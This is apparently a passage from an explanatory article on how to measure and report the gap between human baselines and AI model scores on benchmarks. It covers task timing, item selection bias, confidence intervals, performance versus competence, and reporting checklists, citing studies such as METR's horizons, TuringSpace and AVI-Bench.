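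These results are compatible. The full test includes tasks that take people seconds and tasks that take hours, and completion time easily shows which of those are harder. It is much worse at ranking the difficulty of two tasks that each take an hour. Kwa and colleagues also note that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models. A developer whose image questions all take between 20 seconds and 2 minutes should therefore expect a much weaker relationship than 0.83.

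METR has since enlarged the test to about 230 tasks and still measures difficulty by human time. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) considers letting a task's difficulty for models differ from the time it takes people. METR calls the effect unclear but thinks it is unlikely to move the estimated horizons outside their margins of error. Even if METR is right about a model's overall horizon, that doesn't make human time a reliable guide to how hard any single task is for a model.

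Completion time also depends heavily on who does the work. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its human times probably overestimate how long experts take, because participants know less about the task than people who do similar work in their jobs.

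The recorded times also leave out failures. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and the researchers averaged only the times of those that did. If three people finish a task in 2, 3 and 4 hours and three others give up after 8, its recorded length is 2.9 hours, the geometric mean of the three successful times. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing models with people's success rates on tasks of each length. METR has given those rates little weight because participants had little incentive to finish long tasks. That is a good reason not to treat the failures as evidence of inability, but reporting the success rate beside the time would show readers what share of attempts the time describes.

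### How long people need to see an image

For images, researchers can measure how long people need to look. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023), Mayo, Cummings and colleagues showed crowd workers photographs of household objects for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A meaningless pattern then replaced the photograph, and participants picked the object's name from a list of 50. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest time at which most people name the object correctly.

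Seven people saw each image at each duration, which gave about 200,000 answers on 4,771 images. That is enough data to compare groups of images, but the value for any one image is uncertain. For example, if 40% of people can recognise an object in 50 milliseconds, there is a 29% chance that at least four of the seven will.

Most of the images from two widely used test sets, ImageNet and ObjectNet, were easy by this measure. Nearly 90% of a model's score on them came from images that people recognise quickly. Most models were much less accurate on the harder images, whereas people tested in a laboratory recognised nearly all of them when they had 10 seconds. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of that drop is out of date, but the measure does not depend on any model.

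Home screens make this measure less precise. When images were set to appear for 17 milliseconds, people in the laboratory were half as accurate as people online. Mayo and colleagues attribute the difference to slow home monitors that kept the image visible for about twice as long as intended.

The measure also leaves out the search for the object, because the researchers cropped each photograph around it. *How hard can it be?* (2017) included search by asking crowd workers whether a given type of object was present in each of 11,540 uncropped photographs, and used their response times to measure difficulty. Those times reflect clutter and small objects, but also how quickly each person responds.

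Recognition itself can be slow. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) tested images cropped or reduced until any further reduction would make the object unrecognisable. People needed far longer to recognise these than the 50 milliseconds that are enough for a full picture. But neither kind of viewing time suits questions that require reasoning. In the living-room example, people recognise the sofa and lamp at once, and the hard part is working out whether someone on the sofa could see the lamp.

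### Difficulty ratings

Rating how hard a task is takes little work because nobody has to solve it. *NeuroState-Bench* (Jia, 2026), a text benchmark about keeping track of changing information, had people rate a sample of its 144 tasks and used its designers' difficulty values for the rest. Agreement between raters was 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

Agreement that high doesn't show that people would fail the "hard" tasks more often. The text of each task includes its difficulty band, so raters who saw the full text may have followed that. Developers can check the ratings by having people attempt perhaps 30 of the rated tasks and comparing the ratings with the success rates.

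Asking a model to rate difficulty is no better. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 models' predictions of difficulty with students' results on examination questions, including medical questions each answered by more than 300 students. The correlation between predicted and actual difficulty averaged 0.28, but was only 0.13 on the medical questions. The models' predictions agreed more with each other than with the students' results.

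### Are the same items hard for people and models?

Tasks that are harder for people are usually harder for models to some extent, but the relationship varies a great deal between tests. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of six text benchmarks from the answers of thousands of language models. It compared these estimates with measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps, and mostly found weak correlations or none. *RIDE* (2025) found a moderate correlation between human ratings of mathematics problems and models' error rates.

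In the table, a positive number means items harder for people tend to be harder for models. The numbers in the first two rows are the square roots of the R² values above, and the others are rank correlations, so the comparison is only approximate.

| Source | Human measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Completion time, all software tasks | 0.91 |
| chelsea | Completion time, main collection of longer tasks only | 0.69 |
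| *RIDE* | Ratings of mathematics problems | 0.52 |
| Kordi and colleagues | Reasoning steps, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.49 |
| Kordi and colleagues | Reasoning steps, MATH (competition mathematics) | −0.08 |

The bottom three rows provide little evidence about which items people fail, because ratings and reasoning steps are only proxies for human results. Another measure of difficulty gives a more favorable result on the same kind of problem. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that typical difficulty for models rose with the human-assigned level, though there were some exceptions and a wider spread at the higher levels.

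Studies with real human results also show a weak relationship between what is hard for people and what is hard for models. Li and colleagues report that difficulty estimated from the models' own answers matched the students' results even less well than the models' predictions did, and that questions hard for students were often trivial for models. In the comparison with children, Tan and colleagues found that item difficulty for children and for models had mostly positive but small correlations within each task. In mathematics, multiplication and fractions were hard for the children, whereas the hardest kind of item for the models was counting objects in a picture. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate mentally than three-dimensional ones, while the reverse was true for models.

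Some weak correlations between human and model difficulties may be due to too few answers per question. If the true correlation is 0.8, but the human difficulties have a reliability of 0.5 and the model difficulties 0.9, the expected correlation is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.9), or 0.54. Too few answers can't explain the results on the medical questions, because hundreds of students answered each question.

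Kang and colleagues compared individual answers to image questions. In guided search, one person's agreement with the majority of the others was 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' best agreement with people in any viewing condition was about 0.4. Three benchmarks with detailed or real-world photographs supplied 30% of all items but 76% of those that the 11 stronger models got right and most people got wrong.

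Few items were easy for people but hard for the best models. Of the 518 items that people got right in guided search, only two were missed by nine or more of the 11 stronger models. A benchmark made up almost entirely of such items is therefore unlikely to arise by chance, and its developers have usually looked for them.

### Keeping the items that models fail

Suppose developers have 1,000 candidate items. People get 90% right, and models X and Y each get 60%. The developers keep only the 400 items that X failed. Y makes some of the same mistakes as X and solves 120 of these, or 30%, while people still get 90%.

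| | All 1,000 items | The 400 items X failed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 90% |
| Model X | 60% | 0% |
| Model Y | 60% | 30% |

The selection tripled X's gap from 30 points to 90 and doubled Y's from 30 to 60. If Y came out a year after X, readers would see a 30-point improvement even though the two models are equally able. X would probably score above 0% on a second run, because it failed some items by bad luck. Keeping only items that people pass widens the gap further by raising the human score.

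Kwa and colleagues warn that choosing test items because current models fail them biases the comparison with people. They cite HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right continuation of a text, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Developers of both removed questions that the best models of the time could answer. Mayo and colleagues see a similar danger in choosing images that are hard for particular models, since models change much faster than test sets. They add that keeping only images that several people quickly label the same way removes the ones people find hard. Using both filters makes people look stronger and models weaker than they would on an unfiltered test.

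Selecting items this way is reasonable because a test that every model passes cannot show what models still lack, and testing people on thousands of items that models already solve wastes money. The bias also matters less when the aim is to find a specific weakness. *Time Blindness* (2025) used videos whose content is visible only in how the picture changes over time. Three people identified the content of about 95% of 120 videos at normal speed, while four models, including GPT-4o, identified none at any of five frame rates. A complete failure by several models on one kind of item suggests a missing ability more than bad luck, though all four models are now old.

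Testing people is especially valuable when developers select items that models fail, because faulty items are overrepresented among them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have a wrong answer key and a model solves 90% of the other 950. It fails 95 sound items and probably all 50 faulty ones, so about a third of the items it fails are faulty. Requiring two people to reach the key's answer independently would remove most of the faulty items, at least where the answer is hard to guess.

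Choosing items that models get wrong is therefore a sound way to find their weaknesses, but it is not a good way to estimate how far models are behind people in general. Developers who want to do both can choose items using human results alone, or also run every model on an unfiltered sample. In the example, X and Y would both score about 60% on that sample.

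## Measuring the gap and judging what it shows

Once developers have sound items and comparable scores, they can calculate the human-model gap by subtraction. The same results can look like a narrow lead or a wide one depending on how developers express them, and the size of the gap is uncertain when few people took part. Even a large and certain gap doesn't show why the model failed.

### Three ways to express one gap

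TuringSpace presents spatial puzzles as interactive CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to keep out bots. A puzzle might ask the player to move a sofa around the corner of a corridor. If the next screenshot shows the sofa is stuck, the player can pull it back and turn it. Each of the 125 tasks is a program that generates new puzzles of the same kind. Ding and colleagues used three versions of every task, or 375 puzzles. Three of the paper's authors, who had not built or reviewed the tasks, each played one version of all 125. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 16 models, played all 375 puzzles.

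| Measure | People | GPT-6 Astra | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 94.1% | 74.1% | 20 points |
| Puzzles failed, out of 375 | 22 | 97 | 4.4 times as many |
| Tasks solved in all three versions | 84.8% | 58.4% | 26 points |

The difference in percentage points is a good measure for claims about how many tasks get done. Given 100 of these puzzles, Astra would solve about 20 fewer than the people would.

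The ratio of failures is better for claims about reliability, because someone may have to notice and repair each failure. It also distinguishes between gaps that are equal in points. A model that scores 40% where people score 60% is also 20 points behind, but it fails only 1.5 times as often. The ratio is unstable when people rarely fail. If the three authors had failed 30 puzzles instead of 22, the ratio would have dropped from 4.4 to 3.2, while the gap in points would have shrunk only from 20 to 18.

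The share of tasks solved in all three versions matters to anyone who plans to give a model the same kind of task repeatedly. It also shows whether failures cluster. Astra's 97 failures fell on 52 tasks, but would have fallen on about 74 if scattered at random, so the model has particular trouble with certain kinds of puzzle. People's 22 failures fell on 19 tasks, close to the 21 expected by chance, so they look more like occasional slips.

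A different person played each version of a task, so the human score of 84.8% is the share of tasks where all three people succeeded, not the share that one person would solve three times. With the same 22 failures, one person playing all three versions could have scored from 82%, if every failure fell on a different task, to 94%, if the failures were concentrated on a few tasks. The gap would then have been between 24 and 35 points, rather than 26.

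### The margin of error

On ALFRED, people completed 91 of 100 simulated household tasks. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of a study, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true success rate. One good formula for a proportion p from n attempts is the Wilson interval:

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.91 and n = 100, this gives 0.895 ± 0.057, or about 84% to 95%. The simpler formula p ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) gives 85% to 97%, but it fails near the top of the scale. For 100 successes in 100 attempts, it gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%.

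Both formulas treat the 100 attempts as independent, but five people attempted 20 tasks each, and someone who struggles with the controls is likely to struggle throughout. Suppose the five completed 20, 19, 19, 18 and 15 tasks. Their scores average 91%, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points, compared with about 6.4 if they differed only by luck. The standard error of the average is 9.6 ÷ √5, or 4.3 points. With so few people, the interval must extend 2.78 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, so it runs from 79% to the maximum of 100%.

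When each person does m tasks, the variance of the average grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between one person's results on different tasks. Even a correlation of 0.05 nearly doubles the variance when m is 20, so 100 attempts provide about as much information as 51 independent ones. If 20 people did five tasks each, the factor would be only 1.2. For the same number of attempts, it is therefore better to test more people on fewer tasks each.

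Kang and colleagues accounted for differences between people by resampling. They drew 100 participants at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, recalculated the average, and did this 1,000 times. This gave an interval of 79.4% to 82.5% around the human accuracy of 81.0% in guided search. Treating the roughly 6,000 answers as independent would have narrowed the interval to 80.0% to 82.0%. Resampling the questions instead of the people gave 79.6% to 82.4%, which reflects how much the score might change with other questions of the same kind.

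With only three players on TuringSpace, the approach from the five-person example gives an interval of about 88% to 100% for the human average. Astra's 74.1% is well below that range, so these people almost certainly outperformed it. But the gap could easily be several points smaller or larger with other players, and these three were co-authors of a paper, not a random sample of any population.

### Why both sides need the same items

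If people and a model answer different items, one side may get easier ones, and a gap can appear or disappear for that reason alone. Using the same items also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose people answer 91 of 100 items correctly and a model 81. If the two sets of items were separate random samples, the 10-point gap would have a margin of error of about 9.5 points. Now suppose that both sides answered the same 100 items, with these results:

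| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 80 | 11 |
| People wrong | 1 | 8 |

Only the 12 items on which the results differ affect the gap, and its margin of error falls to about 6.5 points. Items that are easy or hard for both sides no longer add noise. (For simplicity, this calculation uses one human answer per item. With several answers from the same people, developers should resample people as well.)

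Published comparisons sometimes average human and model scores over different sets of tasks. *AVI-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on 14 tasks that combine sound and vision, reports averages of 92.6% for people and 57.2% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. The human average covers only 11 of the tasks, while the model's covers all 14. On the 11 shared tasks, Gemini-2.5-Pro averages 58.2%, so the gap is 34.4 points instead of 35.4. The difference is small only because the three tasks left out of the human figure were, on average, about as hard for the model as the other 11.

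### Performance and competence

Even a precisely measured gap can reflect the test more than the ability researchers want to measure. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, the underlying knowledge or capacity, and performance, which is what a person or machine does when tested.

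Infants look longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported things to fall, even though they drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may fail to speak English only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some signs but not the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees have a real limit on language.

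Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to meet the same standard, and gives an example in which a gap remained. Nine image-recognition networks learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Both sides had the same two possible answers, and because people did better, limits on human eyesight could not explain the gap. Firestone concludes that the networks really lacked some competence. They are far older than today's models, but it is still true that missing competence becomes a stronger explanation as researchers rule out the others.

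Andrew Lampinen revisited an earlier finding that people handle nested sentences better than language models do. In "The dogs that the boy who the teachers know feeds bark", for example, a reader has to match "bark" with "dogs" across two other clauses. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) recount in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that the people in the earlier research had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got the sentences with no introduction to the task. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tried on people.

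A few examples in a prompt differ from a training session, so the conditions for people and models were still only roughly matched. But the result is strong evidence against the original conclusion, because models that could not track nested grammar would not have succeeded after a handful of examples.

Millière and Rathkopf use Lampinen's study to illustrate anthropocentric bias, or judging models by human standards without good reason. One form of the bias is assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability, when an unrelated obstacle may have caused it. The other is dismissing a success because the model reached it in a way that people don't. A model with a general method for addition can add, even if no person uses that method, but a model that has memorised a long list of sums can't, because it fails on any sum outside the list.

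One obstacle they discuss is the amount of computation a model may use before it answers. TuringSpace shows how much this can matter. Ding and colleagues ran four models on one version of the 125 tasks at every reasoning setting.

| Model | Lowest setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.6% | 74.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 28.8% | 52.8% |

At the lowest reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5.5 seemed to lack most of the skills the puzzles require, but at the highest it solved nearly three-quarters of the puzzles. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 29.6% and 33.6% at every setting, so a shortage of reasoning time does not explain its failures.

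Obstacles can lower human performance too, which critics of AI sometimes forget. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. The obvious remedy is to measure what people can do. AVI-Bench's developers checked every item by hand and could have assumed a perfect human score, but they tested people instead. Participants could replay the recordings as often as they liked, yet scored only about 86% on two of the audio tasks.

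### The case for counting ordinary failures

People who rely on a model are affected by how it actually performs. If it misreads an X-ray because the prompt contained no examples, its competence to read the X-ray correctly with examples doesn't help the patient. Firestone accepts this and distinguishes the question of whether machines resemble human minds from the engineering goal of building useful machines, noting that strange failures make it harder to bring such systems into everyday life.

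For claims about use, then, both people and models should be tested under their usual working conditions. Ding and colleagues ran most models at medium reasoning effort for such a reason, since a person passes a CAPTCHA in about half a minute. If radiologists read scans at the end of a long shift, a human baseline for that job should include the mistakes they make when tired.

The appeal to hidden competence can also excuse too much, because if researchers could blame every failure on an unnamed obstacle, no result could show that a model lacks an ability. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, which argues for studying the differences between people and networks, leaves open how many of those differences result from unfair tests. Researchers can settle a particular case by naming the obstacle, removing it and testing again, as Lampinen did.

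Researchers may still disagree about what counts as an obstacle. Language models did worse on letter puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?) when the alphabet was shuffled. One team took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a software tool. Counting is an obstacle when testing whether a model can reason by analogy, but part of the task when testing whether it can solve these puzzles.

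TuringSpace raises a similar problem. Ding and colleagues classified 380 failures by the three strongest models, attributing 57% to misreading the screen and none to clicking in the wrong place. The paper's stated subject is acting in a visual world, which includes reading the scene correctly, so misreading the screen is a failure of the ability being tested. It would be a separate obstacle if the puzzles were meant to test spatial reasoning alone.

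### Equal scores with different mistakes

Two scores can be equal even when people and a model fail on entirely different items. To measure the overlap, Kang and colleagues first found the human consensus on each item, which counts as correct if at least half of the participants answered correctly. They then counted the items on which the model was right and the consensus wrong, or the reverse. The disagreement ratio is this count divided by the count expected if the model made the same number of mistakes at random:

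disagreement ratio = observed disagreements ÷ (N × (a(1 − h) + (1 − a)h)),

where N is the number of items, a is the model's accuracy and h is the share of items that the consensus gets right. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance, and 0 means that both sides miss exactly the same items.

Suppose the consensus and a model each get 80 of 100 items right. If their mistakes were independent, one would be right and the other wrong on an average of 100 × (0.16 + 0.16) = 32 items. The accuracy gap is zero in every row below, but the overlap between their mistakes differs.

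| Items missed by both | Disagreements | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 24 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 32 | 1 |
| 0 | 40 | 1.25 |

If SigLIP, an older model that processes the image and the text separately, had made its mistakes at random, it would have disagreed about 430 times with people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds. It actually disagreed about 370 times, a ratio of 0.87. SigLIP and these participants therefore missed the same questions only slightly more often than chance would predict.

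The ratio of actual disagreements to those expected from random mistakes was at least about 0.6 for every pairing of a model with a group of viewers. It was about 0.37 between one person and the majority of the others in guided search. InternVL2.5-1B, a small model, scored 75.9%, almost the same as the 75.8% people scored when they saw the question only after the image. Despite this similar accuracy, the model disagreed with the human consensus at least about 60% as often as it would have if its mistakes were random.

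Even with a 12.5-point lead over people, Gemini-3.8-Flash missed 28 of the 960 questions that the guided-search consensus got right. Such differences matter when deciding whether a model should replace people or work with them. A person checking the model's answers may catch errors that a second run of the model would repeat, but the check adds little if the person and the model make the same mistakes.

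A low ratio is weak evidence that people and a model see in the same way. Blurred or crowded images are hard for almost anyone, which is enough to make mistakes overlap. Kang and colleagues tested for this by shuffling each model's results among questions of similar difficulty for people. For most of the older models that process image and text separately, shared difficulty and low accuracy explained the resemblance to people who had only a glimpse. Nine of the 14 models that process the two together, including all the strongest, resembled people in guided search more than this explanation predicts. The researchers still describe the result as people and models missing similar items, not as evidence of a shared mechanism. Some of the apparent disagreement is also noise in the human answers, because there are so few per item.

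Averages can hide differences between models as well. On AVI-Bench, GPT-4o averaged 40.7% and Gemini-1.5-Pro 40.4%, but on basic questions about sounds they scored 0.4% and 17.9%.

Wang and colleagues report that six people far outscored Gemini-2.5-Pro, and say that models must close the gap. But they also warn that direct comparisons between people and models "can be misleading", because recent models beat people on many benchmarks. They prefer to ask whether a model's abilities are balanced across tasks, senses, stages of thinking and unfamiliar material.

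Their stated reason is weak, since outscoring people on one test does not make a model's lower score on another misleading. Better reasons for caution are that six people took part in a pilot on some of the tasks, and that a single gap can't show which ability is missing. The gaps on individual tasks are more useful. They range from 11 points, on noticing that a sound does not match anything in the picture, to 74 points, on basic questions that require both sound and vision.

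### From a gap to "this task is hard"

A gap shows that people did better than a model, not that the task is hard. For example, people found every category of TuringSpace easy, as its developers intended.

| Kind of task | People | GPT-6 Astra | Human-model gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations in one view | 97.3% | 72.0% | 25.3 |
| Mental rotation, folding and cutting | 92.0% | 85.3% | 6.7 |
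| Moving objects with feedback | 93.3% | 85.3% | 8.0 |
| Planning several moves ahead | 93.3% | 76.0% | 17.3 |
| Following changes over time | 94.7% | 52.0% | 42.7 |

People scored about 5 points higher at following changes over time than at mental rotation, while Astra scored 33 points lower. The size of the gap therefore depends almost entirely on Astra's score. The results show that following changes over time was hard for Astra at this reasoning setting.

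Training can also make the task easier for a model. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on 55,000 worked solutions to new puzzles generated by the same programs, and its score rose from 1.6% to 33.1%. It also gained 9.9 points on VSI-Bench, which uses videos of real rooms that look nothing like the puzzles, so it had learned more than the puzzle format. Before calling a task hard for models, developers should also rule out errors in the answer key and items chosen in a way that favours people.

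### From no gap to "the model has the human ability"

A small test can easily miss a gap. If people score 91% and a model 88% on separate samples of 100 items, the true difference could be from about 11 points in people's favour to 5 in the model's. Someone who wants to claim equality should decide in advance how small a difference would be unimportant, then check that the whole range of plausible differences lies within that limit. For scores near 90% and a limit of 3 points, this takes about 770 items in each sample, even if the observed scores are identical.

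Even on a large test, equal scores are weak evidence of equal ability if there is another way to get the answers. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, gives the example of GPT-3, which one researcher judged comparable to nine-year-old children at understanding that others can hold false beliefs. When another researcher made small changes to the test stories that left the reasoning the same, the model failed. GPT-3 is obsolete, but newer models need the same kind of check.

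Developers can test other explanations directly. When Kang and colleagues withheld the images, the accuracy of the models they tested fell to between 49% and 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini-3.8-Flash dropped from 93.5% to 55.2%, so guessing from the wording can't be the main reason it outscored people. New versions of each puzzle, such as those TuringSpace generates, help rule out memorised answers. If a model still matches people after checks like these, the fact that it makes different mistakes is not a good reason to deny that it has the ability.

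### From a benchmark to real use

In practice, a model's success rate may matter more than its distance from people. Despite the 20-point gap, TuringSpace puzzles would not work as CAPTCHAs against Astra, which would get in about 93% of the time if a website offered a second random puzzle after a failure. The puzzles would still stop weaker bots.

The mix of easy and hard cases also differs between a benchmark and a job. Suppose people get 98% of both easy and hard cases right, while a model gets 98% of easy cases and 58% of hard ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, the gap is 20 points. In a job where only 5% of cases are hard, the model scores 96% and the gap is 2 points. However, this smaller gap isn't reassuring if the rare hard cases are the dangerous ones.

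A model that matches people on a benchmark may not match them at work, where people can ask a colleague, notice that an instruction makes no sense, or refuse to guess. Wang and colleagues state that benchmark performance alone cannot guarantee safety in the real world. An organisation deciding whether to use a model should test it on a sample of the organisation's own cases, use its usual staff and equipment as the human baseline, and record the consequences of each failure.

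## Reporting a human baseline and reusing an old one

Readers can judge a human-model gap only if the benchmark's developers describe whom they tested and how, and most developers don't. Kang and colleagues audited 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images included in the open-source testing toolkit VLMEvalKit as of January 2026. Of these papers, 52 have no human baseline. Of the 49 that have one, 28 omit the number of participants, only one states a time limit, and only one gives the screen resolution.

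Forty of the 47 published human scores are above 70%, and benchmark developers often use them to argue that their test is worth taking. Because details are missing, a reader can't tell whether a score came from a careful study of 50 people or from one author working for an afternoon.

Earlier language benchmarks had the same problem. Stanford's AI Index for 2021 reported that some models had outscored people on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests. When Cowley and colleagues looked up the studies behind the human scores, they found that various papers left out the number of participants, how the researchers had recruited them, how much participants' scores varied, or what exactly participants had to do.

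### What to report

Three documents give guidance on this. Cowley and colleagues, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Sandia National Laboratories, wrote theirs in 2022 for machine learning researchers who have never run a study with people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a 2025 checklist for AI companies' published reports on chemical and biological tests. Researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI, Stanford and elsewhere wrote it in consultation with 23 experts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued its guidance in July 2026 for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests.

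The table combines their advice with the list that Kang and colleagues drew up for images.

| What to report | Why it matters | Recommended by |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants, and answers per item | The ImageNet human error rate of 5.1% came from one person | Cowley and colleagues, Kang and colleagues |
| How they were recruited, and their relevant training | The score describes this group, not people in general | Cowley and colleagues, *STREAM (ChemBio)* |
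| Which items people took, and any difference from the model's test | An easier subset raises the human score | Cowley and colleagues, *STREAM (ChemBio)* |
| Instructions, practice, pay and permitted tools | They affect effort and understanding | *STREAM (ChemBio)* |
| Time limit, question order, image size and zoom | Small details can be invisible on a small screen | Kang and colleagues |
| Answer options and scoring rule | Extra options lower scores | Kang and colleagues |
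| Average, spread between people, and agreement | The same average can come from similar or very different people | Cowley and colleagues, Kang and colleagues |
| Model version, prompt, reasoning setting and harness | A model's score can more than double with its reasoning setting | International Network, *STREAM (ChemBio)* |

Cowley and colleagues go into the most detail about participants, asking researchers to collect background information, ask about equipment, and keep members of the team out of the sample. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is the most useful of the three when there is no human baseline, because it requires developers to explain why and offer another point of comparison. It grades only the reporting, so a badly designed baseline can still get full marks if its developers describe it well.

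The International Network gives the least guidance on human baselines. It suggests using them but doesn't list what to report about them. It is stronger on the model's side of the comparison, where it asks for enough detail to repeat the run, including which company hosted the model.

The list should also include the number of people excluded, with the score before and after exclusion. Even Cowley and colleagues report only that 134 participants remained after their quality checks, not how many they removed. The individual answers should be published as a data file too, so that anyone who later corrects the answer key can rescore the people as well as the models.

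A paper should also report results by category. In their own study, Cowley and colleagues taught people and a neural network five kinds of invented object from five examples each, and a new kind from a single example. On hard trials with the familiar kinds, the network scored 79.6% and people scored 71.9%. On hard trials with the new kind, the network scored 36.7% and people scored 70.4%. An overall average would have hidden that the network fell behind only on the kind it had learned from one example.

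### Three AI companies' reports

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three companies' spring 2025 reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the STREAM checklist. These reports were among the most detailed available. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one report gave at least the minimum information. None did so for the other seven, which included showing an example question and fully describing how the company got the best performance out of its model. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing them. The reports predate the checklist, so the results describe practice in early 2025, not current practice.

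Google's Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the same six tests to Google's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than experts on three tests and about the same on the other three. That result is much more worrying than a modest improvement on the previous model, and readers could not have seen it in the original chart.

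The new chart, though made by people who specialise in reporting standards, has its own problem, which its caption acknowledges. It borrows a human score from a virology test in which experts had to select every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when it had to pick one option and 44% when it had to find them all, and the older o1 dropped from 59% to 35%, though the questions also differed slightly. Experts would probably also have scored higher if they had needed to pick only one option, so the comparison favours Gemini by an unknown amount.

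### Eight graduate students as "human performance"

SpatialViz-Bench has 1,180 problems about mentally turning, folding and cutting objects. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025) report a human score of 82.5% and a best model score of 44.7%. The human score comes from eight graduate students in mechanical engineering and computer science, chosen for their strong background in spatial reasoning. Each student answered 72 problems, with unlimited time but no scratch paper.

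This description is better than most in the audit, and it shows that the score could be too high or too low as an estimate of what most adults can do. The students were probably better at such problems than the public, but they could not make notes and might have scored higher with paper. Most of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

Wang and colleagues publish a score for each of the 12 tasks, so readers can also check the total. The human total weights every task equally, while the models' totals give more weight to tasks with more problems. The human score is 81.6% when calculated the same way as the models' totals. That is less than a point from the published human total, but the difference could be larger on a benchmark whose tasks vary more in size.

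Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, reuse one of these task scores. They gave GPT-5.2 problems in which one of three stacks of cubes cannot be a rotated version of the original. The model solved 50% of them directly, and between 50% and 62.5% with a tool that let it turn the objects and view them from other angles. Their table lists these results below a "Human Performance" score of 79.16% but does not identify who took the test.

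The human score does not support the paper's remark that even a child can solve the problem without much difficulty, since graduate students chosen for their spatial ability got about a fifth of the problems wrong. The main finding is safer because it doesn't depend on the human score. GPT-5.2 solved up to 97.5% of the problems when the tool could reset every object to the same standard view, so the model could compare the pictures once they were lined up but could rarely line them up itself.

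Anyone who wants to reuse a human score should first check the study that produced it against the new use. These are the results of those checks for the 79.16% score.

| Question | Answer for the 79.16% | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Who took the test? | Eight graduate students with strong spatial skills | Name the group instead of writing "human performance" |
| Which items did they take? | About six of the 80 rotation problems each | Score the model on the same problems, or test new people |
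| What help did they have? | No paper and no tools | Compare it with the model's 50%, not with its score when using the tool |
| How precise is the score? | Roughly 66% to 88% | Give the range, and don't rely on small gaps |
| Has the benchmark changed? | A program can generate new problems | Check that the difficulty is still the same |

The range assumes 38 correct answers out of 48, the total if eight people each answered six problems, and treats the answers as independent, so it understates the true uncertainty. GPT-5.2's accuracies are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that it was tested on 40 problems, half of those available. The people and the model may therefore have faced different mixes of easy and hard problems. The 29-point gap is probably too large to result from these differences alone, but its exact size is uncertain.

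These checks matter more than the age of a human score. People's ability to rotate a shape in their heads hardly changes in a few years, so an old score can still be valid if the items and conditions are the same. But the rule for calculating the baseline can change in that time, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, and scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

### Documenting borrowed scores

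*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to reuse human scores openly. It adapts ten experiments from psychology and economics so that AI agents can complete them in a web browser. Nobody has yet tested people on the new versions. Instead, the paper lists where the human figures for each experiment come from and how the new version differs from the original study.

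Of the 31 human reference values for accuracy, the researchers calculated 24 from data released by the original studies. Three others are estimates based on published statistics, two follow from the design of the new task, and two are targets the researchers set for how often a participant should run out of time.

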